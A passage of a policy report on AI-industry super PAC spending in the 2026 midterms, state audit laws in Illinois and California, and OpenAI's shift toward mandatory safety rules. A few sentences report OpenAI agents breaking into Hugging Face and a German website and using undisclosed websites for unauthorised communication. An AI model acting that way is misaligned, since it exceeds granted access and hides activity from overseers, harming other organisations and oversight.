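| North Carolina 4th | Valerie Foushee, Democrat | Public First | over $1.6 million | Won |
| Illinois 2nd | Jesse Jackson Jr., Democrat | Leading the Future | about $1.4 million | Lost |
| Illinois 8th | Melissa Bean, Democrat | Leading the Future | about $1.1 million | Won |

The Texas figures come from the Tribune and run only to February or March. The Foushee figure comes from *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, and the Illinois figures come from Common Dreams. Transformer tracked the winners in Illinois and North Carolina.

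The money probably mattered in some of these races. American Mission, Leading the Future's super PAC for Republicans, paid for nearly half of all the advertising on Gober's behalf. Tom Sell, however, had already won 40 percent of the vote in the first round, more than double any rival's share, before American Mission began spending on him.

Public First's spending most plausibly affected the result in North Carolina. Foushee, the incumbent and a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly beat a progressive challenger, according to NDTV Profit. The margin was small enough that Public First's $1.6 million could have decided the race.

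Public First's choices in Texas are harder to reconcile with its aims. One of its super PACs spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Republican running in the state's 9th district. She told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and looked forward to helping write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asks Congress to override state AI laws, which Public First opposes.

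In Illinois, Leading the Future backed two former members of Congress, one of whom won. Fairshake, the crypto industry super PAC that was the model for Leading the Future, spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who still won the state's Democratic nomination for the Senate (Fortune, 2026).

### Why Leading the Future chose Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York State Assembly, entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025 to succeed Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who was retiring. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary would almost certainly win the seat.

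Leading the Future says it opposes policies that stifle innovation and the people who support those policies, and Bores had written the RAISE Act, one of the country's two main laws on frontier models. But his potential vote in Congress does not explain an $8 million campaign against him. White told WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on federal AI law, and that the super PACs mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Leading the Future's treatment of Bores's opponent supports her reading. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, also wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future did not mount a similar campaign against Lasher, who held much the same views as Bores but was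 less closely identified with the law.

The first advertisements attacked the RAISE Act. One claimed that laws like it would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", the argument OpenAI and the trade associations had made to legislators. By February the advertisements had shifted to immigration. Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data company whose customers include ICE. *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* (Wright, 2026) quotes the new advertisement: "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that."

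Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and profited from it, is a donor to Leading the Future, so he was helping to pay for an attack on Bores for having worked there. Bores replied that he had quit over the ICE contract and given up millions of dollars as a result. The shift to Palantir as a subject suggests that the network did not expect Manhattan Democrats to reject a candidate for regulating AI companies.

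### How far the money explains his defeat

Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg was a distant third. Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million against Bores, but he had much more money on his side.

| Outside money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.1 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, for Lasher | $10 million |
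| Public First, for Bores | about $15 million |
| You Can Push Back, for Bores | $3.3 million |

Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, set up You Can Push Back. Totals for the AI money vary slightly depending on which groups are counted. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the support for Bores at $19 million. By any of these counts, the money for Bores and the money that helped Lasher were nearly equal, at $18 million to $19 million each, so it is hard to argue that Leading the Future simply outspent Bores.

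Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin had supported the same kind of laws as Bores and had an interest in this explanation, but Weigel's reporting from the time of the first attacks supports it.

Eight million dollars of attack ads may have lost Bores a few thousand votes by June, but without the ads he might never have been close enough for those votes to matter. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Rogelberg reported that Lasher was expected to win, and Lasher had been an aide to Bloomberg, his largest supporter.

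NDTV Profit described Bores's defeat as possibly Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. If the group aimed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, it failed, because Lasher pledged to pursue much the same agenda. He told the AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Public First also fell short. It had spent more on Bores than on anyone else and wanted to show that a champion of AI regulation could win with its help.

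Leading the Future also lost donors because of the contest. Greg Brockman dropped the rest of his pledge after OpenAI's employees objected strongly to his part in the race. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

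### The November results

After the primaries, both networks mostly withdrew from races that either party might win. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He quoted Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. The networks might also have judged primaries a better use of the money, as Leading the Future maintained.

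Bloomberg's count of the results, which NDTV Profit republished, allows a first comparison.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Win rate | 85 percent | 59 percent |
| Spending per candidate backed | about $1.1 million | about $3.7 million |

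One of the two uncalled races was for the Senate in Mississippi, where Leading the Future had backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. She appears to have lost, because Democrats had 54 seats the morning after the election, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided, and finished with 56. The network's final total is therefore either 41 or 42 wins out of 48 (85 or 88 percent).

Average spending per candidate needs more correction than the win rates. Leading the Future's $54 million includes $8.1 million it spent opposing Bores. Excluding that money, the group spent a little under $1 million per candidate it supported. If Bores is one of the 17 candidates Public First supported, Public First spent an average of about $3 million on each of the other 16.

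Not all of the $54 million went to campaigns for Congress, either. Leading the Future had raised about $75 million and, as Stan reported, ended the election with just over $20 million. The difference is about $55 million, so the $54 million is probably everything the network spent, including overheads and state races. It spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan, for a total of roughly $37 million. If White's total of $79 million is right, at most $42 million is left for Public First and all the smaller groups, far less than the $63 million that Public First claims. Public First's figure may include staff, issue advertising and transfers to other committees, such as $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener. Super PACs don't have to file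 their accounts for the last weeks of the campaign until early December, and Public First's non-profit arm may never itemise much of its spending in FEC records.

### Who won and who lost

Leading the Future's largest spending in the general election was in support of Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Two super PACs connected to the network spent $4.8 million on her in the final weeks. NDTV Profit reports $4.1 million, perhaps because it counted only some of the payments. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, and no Democrat had held the seat since 1964.

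The nickname shows that Andrews thought the issue would help her, but not that AI decided the race. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and Iowa that day, in a national swing against Trump's party. Leading the Future backed two Republican House candidates who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Lori Buckhout in North Carolina. Its Democratic side did better. Jared Moskowitz, who had received over $300,000 of its support in his Florida primary, held a contested seat.

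Two candidates who wrote state AI laws won House seats with help from Public First. Scott Wiener will represent San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, whom NDTV Profit described as the architect of Colorado's AI law, won that state's 8th district after making AI regulation a central part of his campaign. Colorado had replaced the law with a weaker one in May. The Democrats Public First backed did better than the Republicans, several of whom lost. The Republican winners included Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

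Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Flint and against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and both lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting the challenger who beat Gomez.

Leading the Future's clearest case of winning a race without getting the policy it wanted was in Florida, where it spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor. Donalds won, but by then he had come out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, was also not an obvious ally after his election to the House. He called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". He could still support a national law that overrides state laws, since federal guardrails can limit how strict state rules may be.

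The advertisements did not commit these candidates to anything on AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video campaigns. An advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC praised McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", and a Texas advertisement called Gober a "MAGA warrior".

### Why win rates are a poor measure

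Most seats in Congress are safe for one party, so a super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. If a group backed 38 candidates in safe seats who all won and ten in close races of whom three won, it would have won 41 of 48 races, or 85 percent. That is the same rate as Leading the Future's, even though the group would have lost most of the races in which its money could have changed the result.

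Fairshake's spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million backed losers. Its win rate was still high because it put small sums into many safe races and very large sums into a few close ones.

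White's method can also be applied to AI money. The *Elections* page of her tracker, Tech Influence Watch, uses the Cook Political Report's race ratings, which range from "toss-up" to "solid" for one party. A race counts as a success if a candidate the industry supported won or one it opposed lost. By that definition, Bores's defeat is a success, even though a co-sponsor of his bill won the seat.

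A better measure of electoral influence would:

- count competitive races separately, and count dollars as well as seats;
- compare each candidate's result with the results of similar candidates in similar districts who received no AI money;
- treat primaries separately, because a seat that is safe in November may have had a wide-open primary in March.

The comparison with similar candidates helps separate the effect of the money from the national swing. The network's money may have had no effect on Graham's race, or it may have narrowed her defeat. Public First's Democrats had an easier year, so its wins don't prove that its money worked.

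Treating primaries separately partly favours Leading the Future. If its advertisements helped Gober win an open primary in a Republican district, they may have influenced who holds the seat for years, an effect that a count of only close November races would miss. But Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win with or without help.

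Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the Tribune that the donors' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits", people who already agreed with them. Even a perfect estimate of how many votes the advertisements changed would not capture this aim. If Roberts is right, the way to judge the money is to see whether the members it helped vote for preemption, and whether they do so more often than colleagues from the same party and similar districts who received nothing. Those votes can't take place until the new Congress meets.

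### Meta and Google in state races

The November tallies cover federal elections, so they leave out most of Meta's spending. Meta had planned to spend $65 million on state races, including $20 million for its California committee, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). In Texas, a super PAC that Meta funds spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries, including races for the legislature and comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Meta has data centres in Texas, and lawmakers there plan to take up the subject in 2027.

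By August, more than $20 million of AI money had reached state races across the country, mostly from Meta and Google, according to a Tech Oversight Project count reported by Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Google is not among the known donors to Leading the Future or Public First, but WYSU reported that it and Meta were both funding a super PAC for California legislative races. This is more direct evidence of Google's involvement than its trade associations' letters, although it doesn't show which bills the company had in mind.

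No win rate comparable to the other two is available for Meta, because the candidates it backed ran under different states' disclosure rules, often for offices that national trackers don't follow. Even a full list of winners would be hard to interpret, since many kinds of state law concern Meta.

### What voters thought about AI

Two-thirds of voters believed that AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. In an NBC survey in March, 57 percent had said that its risks outweighed its benefits. The questions differ, so the gap isn't a precise measure of change. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan.

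People who dislike AI may still vote on other issues. Exit polls found that the economy was the most important issue for voters, followed by the state of democracy, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th.

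Data centres probably mattered more to voters than frontier safety, because people notice a large building nearby and a higher electricity bill. Miller and colleagues reported that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both campaigned on unease about data centres. Neither victory is strong evidence of whether voters want companies to publish safety frameworks. Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but that overstates them, because the election was decided mainly by other issues. Supporting AI regulation does seem to have done candidates little harm.

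### Does the money deter legislators even when it loses?

Kovacevich said the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who writes an AI law without the industry's consent can expect Leading the Future to attack, and one who champions regulation can expect help from Public First. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, told the Tribune that the prospect of spending in future elections would at least make policymakers listen to the industry and might make some afraid to oppose it.

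The spending could deter legislators even if it never defeats a candidate. Consider a state legislator who hopes to run for Congress and is deciding whether to sponsor an audit bill. Even if she doesn't expect $8 million to defeat her, she might drop the bill because she would have to raise money to answer the advertisements, spend months on the subject and perhaps lose a race she could have won quietly. Her decision would leave no vote or filing to count. The argument is therefore plausible but very hard to test. Its supporters can explain any result, since a defeat for Bores would frighten legislators and a victory would still have shown them how much money they could face.

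The visible evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that AI money did not deter politicians. Wiener and Rutinel moved up from state legislatures to Congress. Doug Fiefia won his Utah primary despite the White House's opposition to his bill. Bores entered his race as an outsider and finished second. He said afterwards that the industry had meant to make people afraid and had instead learned "how ready people are to push back". Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expected members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money. But these examples include only politicians who went ahead, not any who were deterred.

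The AI industry's political spending may work better for gaining access to politicians than for frightening them. Donors connected to AI companies gave about $109,000 directly to Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and $104,000 to House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, according to Tech Influence Watch. Both held safe seats, so the donors can't have expected the money to decide those elections. Access to party leaders is most useful for delaying a bill or changing a clause in it.

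Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Opponents of a bill need 41 senators, and Republicans will have 44. Leading the Future could therefore lose most of its close races and still keep Congress from passing a law its donors dislike. But it would also need 60 votes for the national standard it wants in place of state laws. If neither side can reach 60, the state laws stay in force. The network says it will spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates it backs.

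## State audit bills and OpenAI's change of position, 2026

The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 let developers decide whether any outsider would check their safety work. In 2026, Illinois required a yearly outside audit, and California began to set standards for auditors. In April of that year, OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes, but by September it was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules.

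### The Illinois liability bill

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, according to PPC Land (2026). The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as mass casualties, if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), quoting Wired, reported that the shield would cover models trained with more than $100 million in computing, which probably meant those of OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

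The first condition would have removed liability for negligence. For example, a developer might carelessly skip a test that any competent rival would have run, and its model might then help someone kill a hundred people. Under ordinary law, the victims' families could argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove that it acted intentionally or recklessly, which usually means showing that it knew of the danger and ignored it.

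The Illinois bill also let a developer that had written a similar safety protocol comply by accepting the EU's requirements for general-purpose models or by making a certain kind of agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had proposed the same two routes to Governor Newsom in August 2025, without success.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Fortune compared it with SB 3261, another Illinois bill, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposed SB 3444, cited a poll by his group in which 90 percent of people in Illinois rejected exempting AI companies from liability. If the poll asked about exemption in general, it would have made the bill sound broader than it was. OpenAI dropped its support for SB 3444 within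 weeks and endorsed SB 315 instead.

### What SB 315 requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6. The state House had passed it 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. The act uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires similar frameworks, model reports and whistleblower channels. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York. Large developers must register with the state from January 1, 2027, and publish frameworks and hire auditors from January 1, 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

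The bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

1. The developer hires a third party with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
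3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departure, and assesses whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

A company that first earns more than $500 million in 2028 would become a large developer on January 1, 2029, and its duty to hire an auditor would begin 90 days later, on April 1.

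Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is accurate for facts about compliance, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an Illinois auditor would have had to say whether OpenAI had departed from its framework and why. But the auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The verifiers proposed in the federal FRONTIER Act would assess the framework itself. Under the Illinois law, the developer also still decides whether to have outsiders test its models and whether to release them.

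The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue under it. Unlike SB 3444, it preserves existing rights and remedies, so victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims. A federal rule can replace the Illinois duties only if it requires equivalent independent audits. The kind of voluntary testing agreement that would have helped a developer under SB 3444 does not meet that condition.

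Lawyers disagreed about whether the law added to the patchwork of state rules. Levi and colleagues wrote that it did, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described an emerging common state model. The definitions support the second view, since one framework could serve all three states. The audit is a new cost but doesn't conflict with anything in California or New York.

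### California's rules for auditors

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, was originally more ambitious. The version before the Assembly in June would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards and stricter "advanced" standards for AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom sponsored the bill, and various technology trade associations opposed it.

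The legislature cut the commission before the final vote. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that Newsom signed on September 9. The law gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence, and must write procedures for removing the designation. The law states that developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under the agency's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

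Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. Diario TI (2026) reports that it creates a state register of AI auditors, with rules on independence, record-keeping and the reporting of results. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has new duties | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | A state agency and the organisations it designates | AI auditors |
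| Must a frontier developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| What it adds | A check on compliance | A way to identify qualified assessors | Registration and professional rules |

California therefore still doesn't require the kind of audit that legislators removed from SB 53. However, its two laws could improve the Illinois audits. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not create a body to license them, so a developer could choose a lenient firm and argue that it was qualified. Once California has a list of designated organisations, developers will find it harder to defend choosing an auditor that isn't on the list.

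### Anthropic, the trade groups and the super PAC

Anthropic also called for stricter regulation in 2026. Its 2025 transparency proposal had no audit requirement. In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quoted, Dario Amodei wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency" and compared AI regulation with aviation safety. He wanted qualified third parties to test powerful models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for their ability to automate AI research. Regulators would block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high standards. Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, evaluators would publish a review of each developer's risk report, including whether they disagreed with its conclusions.

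This goes further than SB 315, which has auditors check compliance, and comes close to the mandatory testing Amodei proposed to senators in 2023. It also goes well beyond what Anthropic accepted in SB 1047, though the company told Newsom in 2024 that stricter rules might make sense within a few years.

The positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI on the three laws are harder to determine because the industry's opposition to SB 813 came from trade associations.

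Investors' groups did not act together. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed SB 315 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future's non-profit, Build American AI, endorsed SB 315 after the legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against Alex Bores. Both endorsements came too late to affect the votes, and the network continued to support candidates who opposed strict regulation.

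### OpenAI's June statement

OpenAI employees had begun to complain about the company's lobbying and about Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had funded. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. On June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a public statement, according to internal Slack messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

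OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs and had no employee-funded PAC. It said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. It also criticised "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

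FEC records support OpenAI's statement about super PACs. The company also said it had made no donations to "political candidates or campaigns", although it had committed a reported $10 million to a California ballot measure on children and chatbots. If it had paid any of that money by June, that second statement is accurate only if "campaigns" means candidates' campaigns.

A month earlier, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had given a different account, telling Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Leading the Future's two leaders. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

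These accounts may be compatible. Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so Leamer could have been referring to the Brockmans' money as OpenAI's. His messages show how one senior figure in the network saw its funders, but they don't prove that OpenAI paid anything, and outsiders can't check Build American AI's donors. The statement's clearer weakness was that it didn't mention Lehane. OpenAI acknowledged that he had been consulted when the PAC was being set up, but a spokesperson said he had no current involvement.

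The statement satisfied some staff. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy that OpenAI had published it. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said that employees could now show it to congressional staff.

Two days later OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda in which it backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and asked Congress to have CAISI evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI still wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks, but only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". This position was much more favorable to the states than the voluntary federal scheme it had proposed in March 2025.

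### The Brockmans' and Conway's withdrawals

About ten days after the June 1 statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give Leading the Future more money. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction" for its employees, according to Stan's summary of a New York Times report. This did not become public until September 30.

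Brockman's message is good evidence that the protest influenced him, but he may have had other reasons too. Leading the Future told the Times in February that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. It had not arrived by the end of March, before Transformer's account of the May meeting and most of the dispute over SB 3444. Brockman might already have had doubts, or he might just have been late. He told an interviewer in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending. Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC, claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused the reversal, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. Brockman also said "at this time", which left him free to give again.

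In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 of their own money for Guardrails Alliance. Donors who listed OpenAI as their employer had also given about $220,000 directly to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who all wrote state AI bills, according to a Transformer analysis cited by Inc. (2026). The two sums total less than 2 percent of what the Brockmans gave. They are still useful evidence of disagreement inside the company, since the donors were paying to elect people whose bills OpenAI had resisted or its president's super PAC had attacked.

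Ron Conway, who withdrew his support in October, had no OpenAI staff to answer to, so other pressures probably mattered more. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that about 100 Democratic campaign workers had published a letter in September urging party leaders to refuse the group's money. The letter came out the month before Conway withdrew, but that doesn't show that it changed his mind.

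### The September post

On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, rules on incident reports and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that governments should agree on when AI development should slow or stop. He said states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted.

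Lehane listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", but the company backed both only after they had passed.

He then endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had not backed some of them before. He didn't say which ones. All four had already passed the legislature, and the endorsement of SB 813 and AB 1405 came on the day that Newsom signed them. The cost to OpenAI also varied:

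- SB 813 regulates no developer.
- AB 1405 regulates auditors.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes, or make the equipment for it, screen for dangerous sequences.
- SB 1119 would make companies that offer companion chatbots assess risks to children, provide parental controls and undergo independent audits.

Only SB 1119 would directly impose substantial duties on a company like OpenAI, so endorsing it was the strongest commitment of the four. SB 1119 and AB 1864 were still awaiting Newsom's decision on September 10.

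Lehane also repeated a request that OpenAI had made in California after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The proposed rule would require a developer to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model broke through that organisation's security during development or testing and materially accessed or changed its systems. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which SB 53 may not, but would require notice only to the affected organisation. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Under the proposed rule, OpenAI might have had to tell the website's owner, but not the public. Lehane said OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents and was still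 working out which ones.

### Support for the federal audit mandate

On September 15 Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate and reported that OpenAI backed only parts of the bill. Partial support resembles the registered position "support if amended", but OpenAI didn't publish a list of the changes it wanted.

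When Yildirim wrote on October 1 that OpenAI was "backing two bipartisan bills" that would force audits on AI labs, she was summarising Lehane's September remarks. Her article does not show that the company had since accepted the rest of the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan's November rewrite made a full endorsement harder because its floor preemption conflicts with OpenAI's June agenda.

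### Which explanations rest on evidence

Lehane attributed OpenAI's endorsement of bills it had previously not backed to "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". He pointed to Astra, the company's newest model, and to research showing that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. Other explanations have also circulated, and the evidence for them varies.

| Change | Suggested cause | Evidence |
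|---|---|---|
| June 1 statement on Leading the Future | Staff protest | An employee's account of the May meeting, and Slack messages |
| Dropping SB 3444 and endorsing SB 315 | Staff protest | Timing only |
| Backing state laws | Deadlock in Congress | Lehane's own account of the strategy |
| September endorsements | Jump in capabilities | OpenAI's statement |
| September call for federal rules | Unauthorised actions by its agents | Timing, and the notice rule that OpenAI requested |
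| All of these | Planned share sale | Timing only |

The capability explanation is plausible, and Anthropic's move towards binding tests in June gives it some support, since Anthropic is a rival with different internal politics and reached a similar position. But it can't account for everything, because SB 813 also changed during the summer. Legislators dropped the standards commission and made clear that developers need not hire anyone. OpenAI might have endorsed the final version because it was milder.

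OpenAI endorsed SB 315 before the Hugging Face attack in July, so the attack can't have caused the company's first move towards supporting audits. The attack probably added to the pressure for a new position in September, when Reuters was also reporting that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. Lehane did not give these incidents as a reason, though much of his post was about monitoring models that break their developers' rules.

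The staff protest over SB 3444 came shortly before OpenAI changed sides, but the bill was already unlikely to pass, so the company gave up little by abandoning it. The evidence for a political motive is stronger. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described state lobbying as Lehane's backup plan after the industry's federal push stalled. He called it "reverse federalism", in which several states adopt similar laws and Congress later turns them into a national standard. Even so, Nathan Calvin of Encode was pleasantly surprised that the company had endorsed mandatory audits.

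The share sale is the weakest explanation. Fortune reported on June 13 that OpenAI had filed for an initial public offering days earlier, and by September both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. A company preparing to sell shares might want to reassure investors and customers about safety, but it might equally want to avoid new legal duties. No known document or statement from inside OpenAI connects the offering to the company's policy.

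### Do the rules favour the companies that asked for them?

Some commentators read OpenAI's requests as self-interested. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, wrote that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and that OpenAI's list suited well-resourced firms. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, called the strategy a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that would protect established companies from competitors. OpenAI already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so it would have less to do to comply than a newcomer.

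Lehane replied that frontier rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, leaving out start-ups and small developers. He also argued that the labs currently write their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. He opposed using safety rules to restrict models with openly published weights.

SB 315 fits his reply fairly well because most of its duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The critics' argument is stronger for a company just above that threshold. A $5 million audit would cost 1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.025 percent for one earning $20 billion. That difference is too small to keep a serious competitor out of a business in which a single training run can cost more than $100 million.

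The criticism applies better to the voluntary standards that Lehane's post wanted frontier labs to develop together. According to Yildirim, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly creating a standards body. If those three write the tests, they can choose ones that their own models and procedures already pass, and smaller labs may have to accept those tests to win customers. Lehane said that industry standards would complement mandatory rules and democratic oversight. For that to work as a safeguard, Congress or the states must pass such rules, and people outside the three companies must help write them.

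## How outsiders have judged the match between words and conduct

*Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, is an early record of what AI companies said they supported. The team spent nine hours collecting the governance proposals that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly backed, including independent audits of models before and after release. Later assessors also looked at bills, letters and donations. Two of them, the Future of Life Institute and Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, did so company by company.

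### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades leading AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on nine companies across 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades in six domains. The indicator "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations" covers public statements, testimony, formal submissions and membership of trade associations that lobby on safety.

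Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in a domain called Information Sharing and has no separate grade. Another indicator is whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model). On the domain's scale, a company earns an A if it "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards", a C if it takes mixed or neutral positions, and an F if its messaging "actively undermines safety regulation".

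| Company | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|
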